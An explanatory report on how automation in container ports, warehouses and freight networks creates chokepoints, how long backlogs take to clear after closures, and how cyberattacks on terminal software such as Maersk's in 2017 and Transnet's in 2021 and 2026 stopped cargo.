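# Systemic vulnerability in automated ports, warehouses and freight networks

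## How cargo moves through automated ports, warehouses and freight networks

Freight automation is the use of software and driverless machinery to decide where cargo goes next and take it there, work that crane drivers, clerks and warehouse staff used to do. It has gone furthest in large container ports and warehouses, and has also reached railway yards and a few public roads. It raises concerns about systemic vulnerability, meaning that trouble in one part of a network can stop much more than that part. Automation might make freight easier to attack, put the same fault into many sites at once, or leave one party able to direct or halt all the machines in a port. Whether it does so depends chiefly on which program makes each decision and which machines cannot move without that program.

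### One container, from ship to shop

Before a ship docks at a large automated port, the terminal has its vessel plan, a file that gives the slot, weight and destination of every container on board. Planners use software to turn that file into an unloading order that keeps the ship stable and prevents the quay cranes from obstructing each other. Shanghai International Port Group has introduced AI-assisted software for planning where containers sit on a ship, as Bylett reported in *AI commercial returns questioned…* (2026).

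Once containers are ashore, software called the terminal operating system records where each one is and determines which stack in the yard it goes to next, how high up, and when. A container leaving tomorrow should not sit under four leaving next week, so the choice of stack determines how much reshuffling the cranes have to do later. The market for this software is small, considering that a terminal's every move passes through it. *Market and systems growth* (Davison, 2026) cites the consultancy PW Consulting's estimate of $798.2 million in worldwide sales in 2025 and its forecast of $1.19 billion for 2032.

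The terminal operating system sends jobs to an equipment control system, which passes them to the controllers on each crane and vehicle. These controllers convert each job, such as fetching a container, into travel and hoist distances. Where a terminal has hundreds of driverless vehicles, a fleet management program also assigns jobs to individual vehicles and keeps them from blocking one another. Some terminals also use an optimiser. Kaleris, which sells the N4 terminal operating system, offers one that keeps reassigning yard cranes as the workload shifts, so that they spend less time travelling empty.

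The kettles cannot leave until customs releases them, and the release reaches the terminal as a message from another organisation's computer. Ports have built shared data exchanges for these messages. *Development of Tuas Next-Generation Port Phase 2 begins*, an older press release from the Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore, announced a single window for dealings with the port, environment and immigration authorities. It also announced a link between the new Tuas terminal and CALISTA, a trading platform on which shipping lines, cargo owners and logistics firms coordinate.

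If the kettles go by road, the haulier books a time through a vehicle booking system, and a camera at the gate reads the container number. These tools are common but not universal. In survey results that Air Freight News published, 64% of terminals used automated gates, 53% used vehicle booking and 51% used automatic character recognition. Only 65% of the intermodal terminals in the survey, where cargo switches between kinds of transport, reported having a terminal operating system.

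If the kettles go by rail, they may pass through a freight hub like the one in Mexico City that *Ferrovalle selects INFORM for smart yard* (Strong, 2026) describes. Ferrovalle, which handled around 550,000 twenty-foot equivalent units (the standard measure of container traffic) there in 2025, is keeping the terminal operating system it built in-house and adding an optimiser on top of it. The optimiser, from the software company INFORM, is due to start work in June 2027. It will recommend where to store each container, how to load each train, and what eight yard cranes, four lifting trucks and 14 tractors should do next. It may assign a container to a train only if the terminal operating system lists that container as cleared by customs. One missing customs message would therefore be enough to keep the kettles in the yard, even if both systems were working well.

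A warehouse management system does the same job in a warehouse as the terminal operating system does in a port's yard. It records the stock, chooses a place for each pallet and sends picking instructions to people or robots. When a shop runs low on stock, transport management software groups its order with others and assigns the load to a truck. Port and warehouse systems are also becoming more closely connected. According to Automotive Logistics, the port operator PSA is building a warehouse complex, due to open in 2027, beside its Tuas terminal, with a data exchange that will combine port information with warehouse records, sensor readings and video.

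### Office computers and machine controllers

Engineers divide these computers into two types. Information technology (IT) handles data such as bookings, billing, email and customs messages. Operational technology (OT) senses and moves physical equipment. When a yard crane picks up the kettles, a sensor weighs the load, a controller checks the weight against the crane's limit and sets the hoist's speed, and someone in a control room watches a screen. The sensor, controller and screen form an industrial control system, the main form of OT in a port. Warehouse conveyors run on the same sort of equipment.

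The terminal operating system counts as IT because it keeps records and sends instructions but does not directly control machinery. Its failure can still stop a terminal without any fault in the operational technology (OT), because working cranes stand idle when they receive no jobs.

The two families are also connected in practice. Ferrovalle intends its cranes to check each container's weight in mid-lift and share the result with the planning software. At Yangshan Phase IV, an automated terminal in Shanghai, operators steer cranes over a fibre-optic network from a control centre more than 30 kilometres away, and can use the same network to steer them from downtown, over 100 kilometres away, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Yangshan Port Phase IV boasts world-class efficiency*. Remote control spares operators a long trip and a dangerous workplace, but it also makes the cranes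 dependent on the network.

### How far automation has gone

Most of the world's container terminals are not automated. Jean-Paul Rodrigue of Texas A&M University counted 76 that were automated in 2025, out of about 850 of relevant size and function. *Automated Container Terminals, 2025*, published by Port Economics, Management and Policy, presents his inventory. It reports that automated terminals make up 9.0% of terminals and 14.7% of total terminal area, though neither figure measures their share of cargo. Their share of area is higher because they average 74.7 hectares, against 51.7 for terminals overall. Those averages alone would give a share nearer 13%, so the 14.7% is best taken as rough.

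Automated terminals differ in how much of the work is automated. About 50 of the 76 terminals are semi-automated, which means that machines stack the containers in the yard while people drive the vehicles between yard and quay. Fully automated terminals also use driverless vehicles for that run. At what Rodrigue calls completely automated terminals, the quay cranes also work by themselves or by remote control. Rodrigue's chart *Automated Container Terminals, Total Hectares, 2025* shows ten of these. They have been the fastest-growing type since 2021, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Cumulative Number of Automated Terminals and Automated Surface*.

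Rodrigue's *The geography of port terminal automation* counted 47 automated terminals in mid-2018, or 8.8% of the total. The number of automated terminals rose by about 60% over the next seven years. The 8.8% share is not comparable with the later 9.0%, because 47 terminals at 8.8% implies a total of only about 530 terminals, while the later share is based on 850.

Yangshan Phase IV, which opened in 2017, is a clear example of orchestration, in which central software assigns work to many machines at once. One control system, which the terminal developed itself, dispatches 29 quay cranes, 121 yard cranes and 155 driverless vehicles. The Shanghai Municipal Government credits the system with raising efficiency by around 30% over traditional operations, but does not say how the gain was measured. The terminal handled more than 8 million twenty-foot equivalent units (TEU) in 2025. A twenty-foot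 container counts as one TEU, and the common forty-foot container counts as two.

Singapore is building a larger port at Tuas, where PSA opened the first berths in September 2022. The port had handled 25 million TEU by August 2026, according to PSA Singapore's *Tuas Port Marks 25 Million TEUs* (2026). Fourteen berths are working, and the company expects 18 by 2027. Tuas passed 10 million TEU only in February 2025, so it has since handled roughly 10 million a year. That is a little under a quarter of the 44.5 million TEU that PSA handled across Singapore in 2025 (Port Technology, *Tuas Port handles 25 million TEUs*), so most of the country's containers still pass through its older terminals.

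In early 2025, Tuas had 11 berths served by more than 300 driverless vehicles, which a fleet management system coordinated. PSA Singapore (2022) had earlier announced a project with a public research institute to write this type of software. The vehicles follow fixed tracks, which they find using embedded radio tags, according to *Automated & autonomous vehicles* by Singapore's Ministry of Transport. PSA broke ground on the port's second phase on 20 November 2026 and plans a fleet of around 1,000 vehicles that, instead of following fixed tracks, will calculate their own routes and adjust to traffic that includes human-driven vehicles, according to AsiaOne's *Tuas Port Phase 2 will secure Singapore’s maritime future for generations* (2026). The phase will have 21 berths, the first opening from 2028, according to Xinhua's *Singapore breaks ground on 2nd phase of Tuas Port, adding 21 berths*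 (2026).

This shifts one decision, the choice of route, from the centre to the vehicle. Something still has to tell each vehicle which box to fetch. A PSA spokesperson told Automotive Logistics that the company uses more than one supplier for its vehicles, fleet management and terminal operating system. In *PSA Singapore is designing the world’s largest automated port*, a promotional feature, PSA's vice president Liang Hui Tan promises that "everything will operate as a single integrated system". Both statements can be true, because different vendors can supply parts that only work together. In that case, buying from several vendors is less of a safeguard than it sounds.

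Warehouse automation is much larger in scale and more uneven across tasks. Amazon had more than a million robots by October 2026, most of them for moving goods, but only several thousand arms able to grasp an item or a parcel. Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026) reports these figures, which Scott Dresser, a vice president of Amazon's robotics business, gave to Ars Technica. The imbalance goes back to 2012, when Amazon bought Kiva, whose low robots slide under a shelf unit and carry it to a worker, so they don't have to pick up individual items. Vulcan, an arm that reaches into crowded shelves, removed the item in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts (90.9%) in the first three months of 2025. About 19.4% of requests went to a person because the system could not plan the pick, and such a handover can send the whole shelf unit on an extra trip.

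Amazon expected to more than double its number of robotic arms in 2026, but it does not keep every system for long. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several arms, as one of the company's newest technologies. Four months later, Amazon had stopped using it in operations.

Most driverless trucks still operate on enclosed sites such as ports. Ports can give them separate roads, as Yangshan does by running automated vehicles on an upper level and ordinary trucks below. The retailer FairPrice and the vehicle maker Zelos use driverless delivery vehicles on public roads in Singapore. In the United States, Aurora Innovation began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in 2025.

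### What the trade calls AI

A highly automated terminal can use far less AI than an office with no robots. People in freight apply the term "AI" to optimisation programs, learned models and AI agents, which fail in different ways.

An optimisation program searches for a good plan under rules people have written. Ten vehicles and ten containers allow 3,628,800 pairings, and the program looks for one with little total travel that also meets every deadline and gives no vehicle two containers at once. It needs no training examples. A bad plan usually results from a wrong rule or wrong data. The scheduling job at Ferrovalle is an optimisation problem of this kind, and Strong's article calls the product an AI platform. Vendors are not the only ones who use the term this way. The press release behind MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics' *MIT CTL and Mecalux Develop an AI-based Simulator to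 Optimize Inventory* (2026) describes a tool for setting stock levels that uses both machine learning and a genetic algorithm, a search method that builds new plans from pieces of the best earlier ones.

A learned model uses past examples to estimate something, such as the number painted on a dirty container or the chance that a crane part will fail this month. Amazon trained one on records of real picks to predict which grip on a parcel would hold. Its Robin robotic arms then succeeded 93.73% of the time, compared with 92.28% under the older method. No one wrote the model's rule for choosing a grip, and it may give a confident wrong answer for an unfamiliar parcel.

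An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions, such as placing orders, without approval of each one. Companies use the word more loosely. Amazon calls Project Eluna "agentic", but Greenawalt describes a system that helps operators make better-informed decisions, and a program that only advises is not an agent in the strict sense. The warehouse robot in Reuters' *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026) responds to conversational prompts, but that does not make it an agent, because a new way to give a machine instructions does not by itself give it a new ability to act.

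All of these are in daily use somewhere. It is harder to say how widely they are used, because most of the figures come from surveys by firms with a commercial interest in the results.

The most recent study of ports was published in November 2026 by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the Terminal Industry Committee 4.0 (TIC4.0). BCG describes TIC4.0 as a non-profit association of terminal operators and their suppliers, so its members both buy and sell the technology. The study drew on 103 industry experts. According to Bylett, 44% of companies said they were scaling up AI or had gone beyond that stage. Some 62% were using or exploring AI to extract information from shipping documents, and 48% to predict maintenance needs, though these figures combine companies that use AI with those only exploring it. Cargo planning and equipment dispatch, which affect the movement of cargo more directly,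 were also among the popular uses. The most common obstacle was uncertain return on investment, named by 41%, followed by data quality at 32% and systems integration at 30%.

Subbu Bhat of Tideworks, which makes terminal software, told an industry conference in 2026 that 43% of terminals were prioritising AI investment, rising to 64% among those handling over a million TEU. Davison reports that Bhat also said interest was "running well ahead of the foundations needed to support it".

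Other parts of the freight business look similar. BCG (2026) surveyed more than 180 logistics providers and their customers in January, with help from the logistics software company Alpega. About 40% of the providers had moved beyond AI pilots, but only one in ten had scaled AI across core operations. In *AI and the New Economics of Rail*, Amar (2026) reports that most of the 70 rail executives BCG surveyed had raised their AI budgets, but few had got results at scale.

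Warehouses report far more use of AI. The Intelligent Logistics Systems Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Mecalux, a warehouse technology company, surveyed nearly 2,000 supply chain and warehouse professionals in 21 countries. According to Maritime Logistics Professional's *AI Likely to Make More Than 25% of Warehouse Operational Decisions* (2026), 56% of organisations said they had agentic AI in large-scale deployment or full integration. This is much higher than BCG's figure of one logistics provider in ten, but the surveys reached different people and asked different questions, and a firm can deploy one agent widely without putting AI into all its core work. Mecalux also sells to the industry it surveyed and, according to the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics, supports the MIT lab. For freight as a whole, BCG's lower figure is probably the safer guide.

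In the same survey, agents could decide on inventory movements without human approval in 51% of the cases where organisations used them, and could correct data in 42%. They could make commitments to customers in only 22% of cases and take financial decisions in 12%. Most often, employees watched the system and could step in, but did not approve each action.

Respondents expected this to go further, with some 57% of organisations predicting that by 2028 AI would autonomously make or execute more than a quarter of their operational warehouse decisions. Among companies that had fully integrated these tools, the share was 70%. Experience may have made those companies more confident, or more confident companies may have adopted the tools first. Respondents had limited evidence for their predictions, because about three in four of the applications had been at their current stage for less than a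 year, and organisations had quantified and documented significant gains from only 36% of the agentic ones.

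## What makes a port, canal or computer system a chokepoint

How much a site's failure would cost others depends on whether it is a chokepoint, which its level of automation does not show. A chokepoint is a place or system that carries a large share of a flow and that its users cannot quickly replace or bypass. A large share alone does not make a busy site a chokepoint, so an assessment needs three measures: the share of the flow that passes through the site, the time needed to send that flow another way, and the spare capacity available for catching up afterwards.

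### Busy straits and hard-to-replace ones

The best measurements of chokepoints come from maritime trade. *Systemic impacts of disruptions at maritime chokepoints* (Verschuur, Lumma and Hall, 2025) traced world trade through 24 straits and canals. About 20% of seaborne trade by value passes through the Taiwan Strait, and about as much passes through the Strait of Malacca. Around 15% passes through each of the Suez Canal, the Bab el-Mandeb Strait at the other end of the Red Sea, the Dover Strait and the Strait of Gibraltar. These shares overlap because a ship sailing from China to the Netherlands passes through all six.

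The estimate of trade at risk multiplies each hazard's yearly probability by the days it would last, the fraction of traffic it would stop and the value of a day's trade. For example, a drought like the one that restricted the Panama Canal in 2023–24 is expected about once in 40 years and would cut traffic by a third for 250 days. That averages out at about two days of the canal's trade a year, or $4.3 billion.

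Across all 24 passages and eight hazards, from cyclones to war, the total is $192 billion a year, or 0.77% of world trade. Most of that cargo arrives late rather than never, so the expected losses are far smaller. They come to $10.7 billion a year from delays, detours, insurance, lost canal tolls and halted production, and another $3.4 billion from higher container freight rates. (The paper's discussion section gives $7.6 billion for freight rates, but the total of about $14 billion from Oxford's Environmental Change Institute fits the lower figure.)

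Dividing the losses by the trade at risk gives a rough idea of which passages are hard to replace. Losses are about 2 cents per dollar of trade disrupted at the Taiwan Strait, because ships can go around the island with a fairly short detour. At the Strait of Hormuz they are about 20 cents, because ports inside the Persian Gulf have no other sea route. The ratio can also be high where the detour is short. At Malacca it is about 16 cents, mostly because piracy raises insurance premiums.

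Gibraltar's estimated trade disruption is low, at under $1 billion a year, only because disruptions there are so rare. It is still a chokepoint, because a closure, though unlikely, would force ships to take a detour of more than 5,000 kilometres.

### Waiting or going round

A ship should go around a closed canal only if the closure will last longer than the detour. Verschuur and colleagues based their model on this rule and assumed a speed of 16 knots, or about 700 kilometres a day. Going around the Cape of Good Hope to avoid the Red Sea adds about 12 days.

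The container ship Ever Given ran aground in the Suez Canal in March 2021 and blocked it for six days, according to Pratson's *Assessing impacts to maritime shipping from marine chokepoint closures* (2023). Queuing turned out to be the best choice for most ships, but their captains could not have known that at the time.

Houthi attacks on ships in the Red Sea between 2023 and 2025 went on far too long to wait out, so a large share of ships took the Cape route. On Verschuur and colleagues' cost figures, 12 more days at sea add about $26 a tonne in fuel, crew and other running costs. The delay itself costs more, because they assume that each day late costs 1% of the cargo's value, or $1,200 over 12 days for $10,000 worth of kettles. Ships that kept using the strait paid insurance premiums of 0.6–2%, which looks cheaper than the delay, but their crews risked being attacked.

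Long detours also tie up ships due at other ports. Devetak, Verschuur and Klimek (2026), in *Adaptive rerouting reshapes impacts of maritime chokepoint disruptions*, simulated 35,954 ships calling at 1,651 ports. When they closed Suez, the largest daily drop in arrivals hardly grew once ships had rerouted. But every extra day of closure reduced total arrivals worldwide by 3.0% of a normal day's arrivals, because ships on longer voyages also reached their later ports late. Closing Suez, Panama and Malacca together led to a loss of 7.7% a day, close to the sum of the separate losses.

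The researchers also varied the information given to ships. Fifty days into the triple closure, the simulated fleet had lost arrivals equal to 4.62 normal days. Announcing the reopening date at the start cut that loss to 3.78 days, while advance warning of the closure alone cut it only to 4.43. The model's predictions for individual ports correlated at 0.65 with what happened after the Ever Given blockage, so it is a better guide to the general pattern than to any one port.

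Shippers can also route cargo around a closed port. On 26 March 2024 the container ship Dali brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six road workers and blocking the channel to most of the port's terminals. The US Army Corps of Engineers restored the channel to its full width and depth on 10 June, 11 weeks later. Until then, shipping lines sent containers to Norfolk, New York and other East Coast ports. Baltimore was a modest container port but the country's busiest for cars and light trucks, so it came much closer to being a chokepoint for vehicles than for containerized goods.

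Shipping lines seldom switch ports for a short closure. In *Port disruptions due to natural disasters*, Verschuur, Koks and Hall (2020) examined 141 disruptions at 74 ports, with a median length of six days, and rarely found one port substituting for another when the disruption was short. All 27 disasters they studied hit several ports at once, which can close the obvious alternative as well as the port it would replace.

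### When there is no way round

On the evening of Sunday 6 December 2026, a hydrogen pipeline caught fire at the Maasvlakte, the part of Rotterdam's port with Europe's largest cluster of container terminals. The authorities closed the N15 road, which disrupted road and rail access, according to Ship & Bunker's *Access to Parts of Rotterdam's Port Area Restored After Hydrogen Pipeline Fire* (2026). By Monday morning ships could move freely again, but trucks and trains could not take cargo inland and staff could not get to work. A port spokesperson quoted in Nieuws.nl's *Waterstofbrand Maasvlakte* (2026) warned that a long closure would affect shipping too.

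The terminal operator ECT said work had stopped. Nieuws.nl's *Containerafhandeling Rotterdam hervat in de avond* (2026) reported that several roads reopened at about 5 pm on Monday and that the port expected container handling to restart that evening. Pascoe's *Maasvlakte hydrogen fire is over, cause still unknown* (2026) reported that the pipeline's owner, Gasunie, had not established the cause of the fire by Tuesday but thought digging might have damaged the pipe.

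The closure did limited harm because it lasted less than a day. The chokepoint was the land access that the terminals share, so an importer that had split its cargo between two rival Maasvlakte terminals would have had both halves stuck.

Hormuz is the same problem on a much larger scale. It carries about 13% of the world's seaborne trade by volume, including oil equal to roughly a fifth of world petroleum consumption. For some Gulf states the share is nearly all their seaborne trade. (The researchers found an error in their country-level figures and posted a corrected version in *Maritime chokepoint dependencies and systemic risks* (2025), so it would be unwise to be more precise.)

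In Devetak and colleagues' simulations, closing the Strait of Hormuz for 14 days barely reduced arrivals worldwide. A 28-day closure led to a loss of 0.74 of a normal day's arrivals, and a 56-day closure to a loss of 2.54 days' arrivals. The loss more than tripled between 28 and 56 days, even though the simulations gave ships the reopening date.

Those figures are model results, not counts of ships in 2026, but ships near the strait did face danger that year. In early December, Ship & Bunker reported that a projectile had hit a tanker off the United Arab Emirates and that US forces had disabled a gas tanker in the Gulf of Oman for violating the Iran blockade. Verschuur and colleagues estimated the trade at risk at Hormuz to be only $1.9 billion a year. That now looks too low, since they based the odds of war between states on records that end in 2014.

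### The queue after reopening

Delays continue after a site reopens. A closure of *D* days leaves *D* days' worth of cargo waiting, and new cargo keeps arriving at the normal rate, so only the site's spare capacity can reduce the backlog. If spare capacity is a fraction *s* of normal traffic, clearing the backlog takes *D* ÷ *s* days. The backlog from a four-day closure takes 4 ÷ 0.25 = 16 days to clear with 25% spare capacity, and 40 days with 10%.

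Ports recovering from storms are close to the 25% case. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) used daily ship calls at 136 ports in 30 countries during 240 typhoons between 2019 and 2025 to model a realistic port for an experiment on AI agents that place orders. Clearing the backlog typically took four times as long as the closure, as it would with 25% spare capacity. Ports lost 1.8 days of normal traffic in the median disruption, and no more than 3.2 days in about nine out of ten.

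The fourfold figure may well make the ports look better at recovering than they are. It comes from the 488 disruptions, out of 683, in which the port made up half of its lost ship calls, so it leaves out the ports that recovered least. It is also based on ship calls rather than containers, and a port can receive all its late ships well before it has moved their containers inland.

Some more optimistic figures measure the time until a port works normally, not the time until the queue has gone. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, says a container port usually takes one to two days to resume full operations after a Category 1 hurricane, the weakest class, but it expects a surge of traffic afterwards. An undated notice from ECT about its Euromax terminal in Rotterdam shows the difference on a small scale. Engineers had fixed a technical fault, but the terminal was still admitting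 only a limited number of trucks an hour.

Spare capacity may also be unavailable when it is needed. APM Terminals' *Temporary adjustment of rail capacity* announced a cut of about 40% in rail capacity at the company's Maasvlakte II terminal from July 2026 to June 2027, to make room for an expansion. The pipeline fire came in the middle of that period, so the terminal had less room than usual to catch up by train.

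Slow clearing of the backlog adds more delay than the closure itself. If all the waiting cargo could leave at the moment of reopening, a four-day closure would produce a four-day queue. With 25% spare capacity, the queue lasts 20 days from the start of the closure, and the total waiting time is five times as large. Verschuur and colleagues' formula for the cost of delay leaves out the time after reopening, so their estimate probably understates the losses at any passage that normally runs near capacity.

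### Whether software can be a chokepoint

A computer system can also meet the definition of a chokepoint. A terminal operating system, for example, handles all of its terminal's flow. Its importance beyond the terminal depends on how much of a region's trade the terminal carries.

When a terminal's computer system fails, the operator can divert cargo to another terminal or hand the work to another system. Diversion works for containers still at sea but not for those already in the yard, because the failed system holds the record of which stack each one is in.

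An operator can switch to a backup quickly if it keeps a second copy of the same software running with current records. Yard records go out of date fast, however. Yangshan Phase IV in Shanghai handles about 900 TEU an hour at its 2025 volume. If its operator had to restore a copy six hours old, the records would be wrong or missing for some 5,500 TEU, and staff would have to locate those containers.

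Switching to another supplier's system in an emergency would probably take more than a few days. Engineers would have to connect it to the cranes, vehicles, gates and customs, load the yard's records and train the planners. Even Ferrovalle's optimiser, which leaves the old system in place, is not due to start until June 2027, although a planned project can move more slowly than an emergency replacement.

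A terminal operating system without a working backup copy meets the definition of a chokepoint at least as well as the Suez Canal does, because all of the terminal's traffic depends on it and replacing it would probably take months. With a working backup, the system is not a chokepoint, however much traffic it handles. An operator can keep a second copy of a program on standby fairly cheaply, which is impossible with a canal, but the copy helps only if the fault that stopped the first does not stop it too.

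The length of a software outage can be harder to predict than that of a canal blockage. Salvage crews can see a grounded ship and estimate when they will free it, but an operator with a corrupted database may have no idea when it will work again. If Devetak and colleagues are right about the value of a reopening date, that uncertainty itself adds to the disruption, because shipping lines cannot tell whether to wait or divert.

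The published estimates of trade at risk leave out software failure. Verschuur and colleagues' estimate of $192 billion covers eight other hazards. ICHCA's *Report on natural hazard risk to global port infrastructure published in 'Nature'* (2023) gives a further $63.1 billion a year for trade at risk in ports, but covers only natural hazards.

### Whether automation uses up spare capacity or adds to it

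Automation can raise the amount a terminal is able to handle. Redekar, Askin and Ju (2025), in *Maritime Port Supply Chain Resilience*, cite a study in which partial automation improved throughput by 12.7%. Whether that helps after a closure depends on what the operator does with the gain. Take a terminal that normally handles 80 containers an hour and could handle 100:

| | Normal traffic per hour | Capacity per hour | Spare capacity, as a share of normal traffic | Days to clear a four-day closure |
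|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 80 | 100 | 25% | 16 |
| Automated, same traffic | 80 | 112.7 | 41% | 10 |
| Automated, with new cargo taking up the whole gain | 92.7 | 112.7 | 22% | 19 |

Operators buy this equipment to make money, so over the years the bottom row seems the more likely outcome. A terminal in that position recovers slightly more slowly than before and has more cargo waiting.

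A terminal that staffs two eight-hour shifts can add a third after a closure, which gives it 50% more capacity and clears a four-day backlog in eight days. An automated terminal that already runs at full speed for 24 hours a day has no spare hours to add. Automated terminals that normally leave their machines idle for part of the night can start them at once, whereas a staffed terminal has to agree overtime and its crews get tired.

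Faster cranes do not relieve a bottleneck elsewhere. If the gate admits only so many trucks an hour, or the railway has lost 40% of its slots, that limit determines how quickly the yard can empty, however many driverless vehicles are available.

It is unclear which effect is larger in practice. Joo and colleagues pooled all their ports, so their fourfold figure cannot show whether automated terminals recover faster than conventional ones. Typhoons provide a natural test. In August 2026, container terminals in Shanghai and Ningbo closed for about three days during Typhoon Dolphin, and Shanghai has both automated and conventional terminals. Comparing how long each type took to clear its queue would be better evidence than either side's general argument.

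## Cyberattacks that stopped ports through their office and planning software

Cyberattacks have stopped container terminals for days even though every crane still worked. In the main cases since 2017, the attacks affected office computers or the terminal operating system. The disruption to cargo depended mostly on which program stopped working and how many terminals shared it, and much less on how many computers were lost.

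### Why cargo stops when the cranes still work

Suppose the terminal operating system fails while the container of kettles is in the yard. Without the record of which stack it is in, staff have to search for it, and they may then have to move other containers to reach it. In a stack five high, a container picked at random has two others on top of it on average, so the crane makes three lifts for a delivery that might take one in a well-planned yard. If staff don't record where they put the two containers they moved, they will have to search for those too.

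Ships could go on unloading for a while, but if drivers put containers in any free space, finding them later takes longer. Refrigerated containers also need a space with a power socket, and certain dangerous goods have to be kept apart.

Even when staff can find a container, they cannot hand it over without knowing that customs has cleared it and that the driver is entitled to it. Daily Maverick described this problem at Transnet, South Africa's state-owned ports and rail company, after a cyberattack in 2021. Without Navis, the N4 terminal operating system that Kaleris now sells, Transnet's terminals were "running blind" and risked losing or misplacing goods, which could have led to expensive legal claims. An operator in that position may decide that stopping work would cost less than continuing.

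Other kinds of cargo were disrupted less than containers, which piled up. According to the South African Government's *Minister Pravin Gordhan commends Transnet for restoring full ports operations* (2021), Transnet's ore, coal and car terminals switched to manual work at once, with little disruption. Workers don't need to find a particular tonne of coal, and they can simply drive a car to the exit. The government may have made the switch sound smoother than it was, since UNCTAD's *Event*, a case study of the attack, mentions delays to grain ships and the diversion of some bulk vessels.

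### Three different events with one name

News reports use "port cyberattack" for three kinds of event. In the first, attackers destroy or lock the port's systems, often with ransomware, which makes files unreadable until the victim pays or restores them from backups. In the second, the operator finds malicious software and switches off a working system to keep the damage from spreading. In the third, attackers copy data but leave everything running, so staff or customers may be harmed but cargo is not delayed.

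An operator that has switched off a healthy system can turn it back on once engineers have checked it, but has to rebuild a destroyed one first. Some attacks combine two of these events, usually because the intruder also copied files before anyone noticed.

### When attackers destroyed or locked the systems

On 27 June 2017, NotPetya, malicious software aimed at Ukraine, spread to the Danish shipping group Maersk and destroyed data on its computers around the world. Reva (2021) writes in *Cyber attacks expose the vulnerability of South Africa's ports* that it affected 76 Maersk terminals. The group had roughly that many terminals in total, but press reports at the time put the number disrupted at 17.

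Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in January 2018 that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. He said the group's volumes fell by only about 20% in that time, because employees took bookings and arranged shipments by hand. Maersk estimated its loss at $250–300 million, not counting its customers' losses.

The rebuilding nearly failed at the start. Maersk kept about 150 copies of its directory, the database that controls who can log in to which computer. These copies constantly updated one another and served as backups, but almost all of them were exposed to the same malware, which wiped every copy it could reach. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired that one survived in Ghana only because a power cut had taken it offline.

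The attack on Transnet began on 22 July 2021. It disrupted container operations in Durban, which handled about 60% of South Africa's container traffic, and stopped the container terminals in Cape Town. Staff recorded ship movements by hand. Reva explains that to get a container released, a shipper had to bring in paper documents and wait for someone to check them. Transnet declared force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a company from its obligations when events beyond its control prevent it from meeting them.

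Durban's container terminals were using Navis again by the night of 27 July, five days after the attack. Recovery began in the yard, and Freight News' *Transnet cyberattack update* described a stage when Navis was working inside the port but not yet at its gate. Truck bookings returned on 28 July, and Cape Town was due to finish registering its stacks the next day. Some terminals in the Eastern Cape were still using manual processes alongside their partly restored systems.

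Part of the delay came from making the network safe to reconnect. According to UNCTAD, Transnet's engineers rebuilt the directory server and updated older operating systems before bringing them back online. An operator that skipped this work would reopen sooner but might be attacked again through the same weakness.

Part of the backlog came from riots earlier that month, which had paralysed Durban's port for over a week and left importers with 40,000 tonnes less cold storage. When refrigerated containers began to pile up after the attack, the ports ran low on the power sockets needed to keep them cold.

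Nagoya, one of Japan's busiest ports, had a shorter stoppage on 4 July 2023, when ransomware disabled the Nagoya United Terminal System, which the port's five container terminals share. The terminals resumed work on 6 July, about two and a half days later. According to Japan's transport ministry, the attack disrupted the schedules of 37 ships, by up to about a day, and the delivery or collection of roughly 20,000 containers. The shared system had presumably made it easier for hauliers to deal with all five terminals, but when it failed, they could not send their trucks to another terminal in the port.

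### When the operator pulled the plug

The port operator DP World handles about 40% of Australia's container trade. On 10 November 2023 it found an intruder in its Australian network and disconnected the network from the internet as a precaution. Ships could still unload, but trucks could not collect or deliver containers at its terminals in Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane and Fremantle. The company reopened them on the morning of 13 November. It later confirmed that the intruder had stolen employees' data.

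DP World cleared its backlog of 30,137 containers by 20 November. The closure had lasted a little under three days, and clearing the backlog took about seven more, or about two and a half times as long as the closure. Ports typically take four times the length of the closure to recover after a typhoon, so DP World was quicker, but the typhoon figure is based on ships, and DP World's ships had never stopped.

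On the afternoon of Friday 4 December 2026, Transnet detected malicious software in Navis and took the system offline. Malinga (2026), in *Supply chain backlogs amid Transnet security incident*, quotes the company as saying this affected its five container terminals nationally. Transnet declared force majeure that Sunday. During the shutdown it gave priority to refrigerated containers and made separate arrangements with customers at each terminal.

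Those five terminals were almost certainly spread across several ports. allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) cites a report by Moneyweb, a South African business site, that they include Cape Town, Ngqura and Gqeberha as well as Durban's Pier 1. Transnet later named the same four when it announced that they were working again. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *South Africa's ports operator races to restore container terminal operations after cyberattack* (2026), instead puts all five in Durban.

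According to SAnews' *Creecy welcomes recovery efforts of TPT Navis terminal operating system* (2026), engineers handed the system at Pier 1 back to its staff early on Monday 7 December, with full operations due from 10 am. Transnet planned to bring terminals back two at a time. SAnews' *Transnet Port Terminals resumes container operations* (2026) reported that all the company's container terminals were loading and unloading ships again by Tuesday 8 December. Transnet said container operations were at about 70% of capacity. Force majeure was still in place, and engineers had yet to reconnect customers and other outside firms to Navis. The company had found no sign that anyone had taken data.

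Transnet said that the restart would allow it to clear four days of accumulated cargo, but that is doubtful at 70% of capacity. A terminal that can handle 100 containers an hour and normally receives 80 would move only 70, so its queue would grow by ten containers an hour even with every crane working. Durban had been congested for months before the attack, which suggests that it had little capacity to spare. Unless ships were staying away, the backlog was probably still growing on 8 December.

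The first terminal was working again in under three days, compared with five days for Durban in 2021. The early shutdown may not explain the whole difference, because the malware may have been different and Transnet had had five years to improve its defences. The two stoppages would have looked much the same to customers waiting at the gate.

A rough calculation suggests that stopping five terminals to prevent damage that might never have happened is often worthwhile. A closure twice as long leaves twice as many containers waiting, each for about twice as long, so the total waiting time roughly quadruples. A ten-day closure like Maersk's therefore causes about 11 times as much waiting as a three-day one. Switching off for three days is worthwhile if the chance of a ten-day closure would otherwise be above (3 ÷ 10)², or 9%. If the likely alternative is a five-day closure, as in Durban in 2021,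 the chance has to be above 36%. Operators rarely know these odds when they have to decide, but the 9% threshold is low enough to explain why they act quickly.

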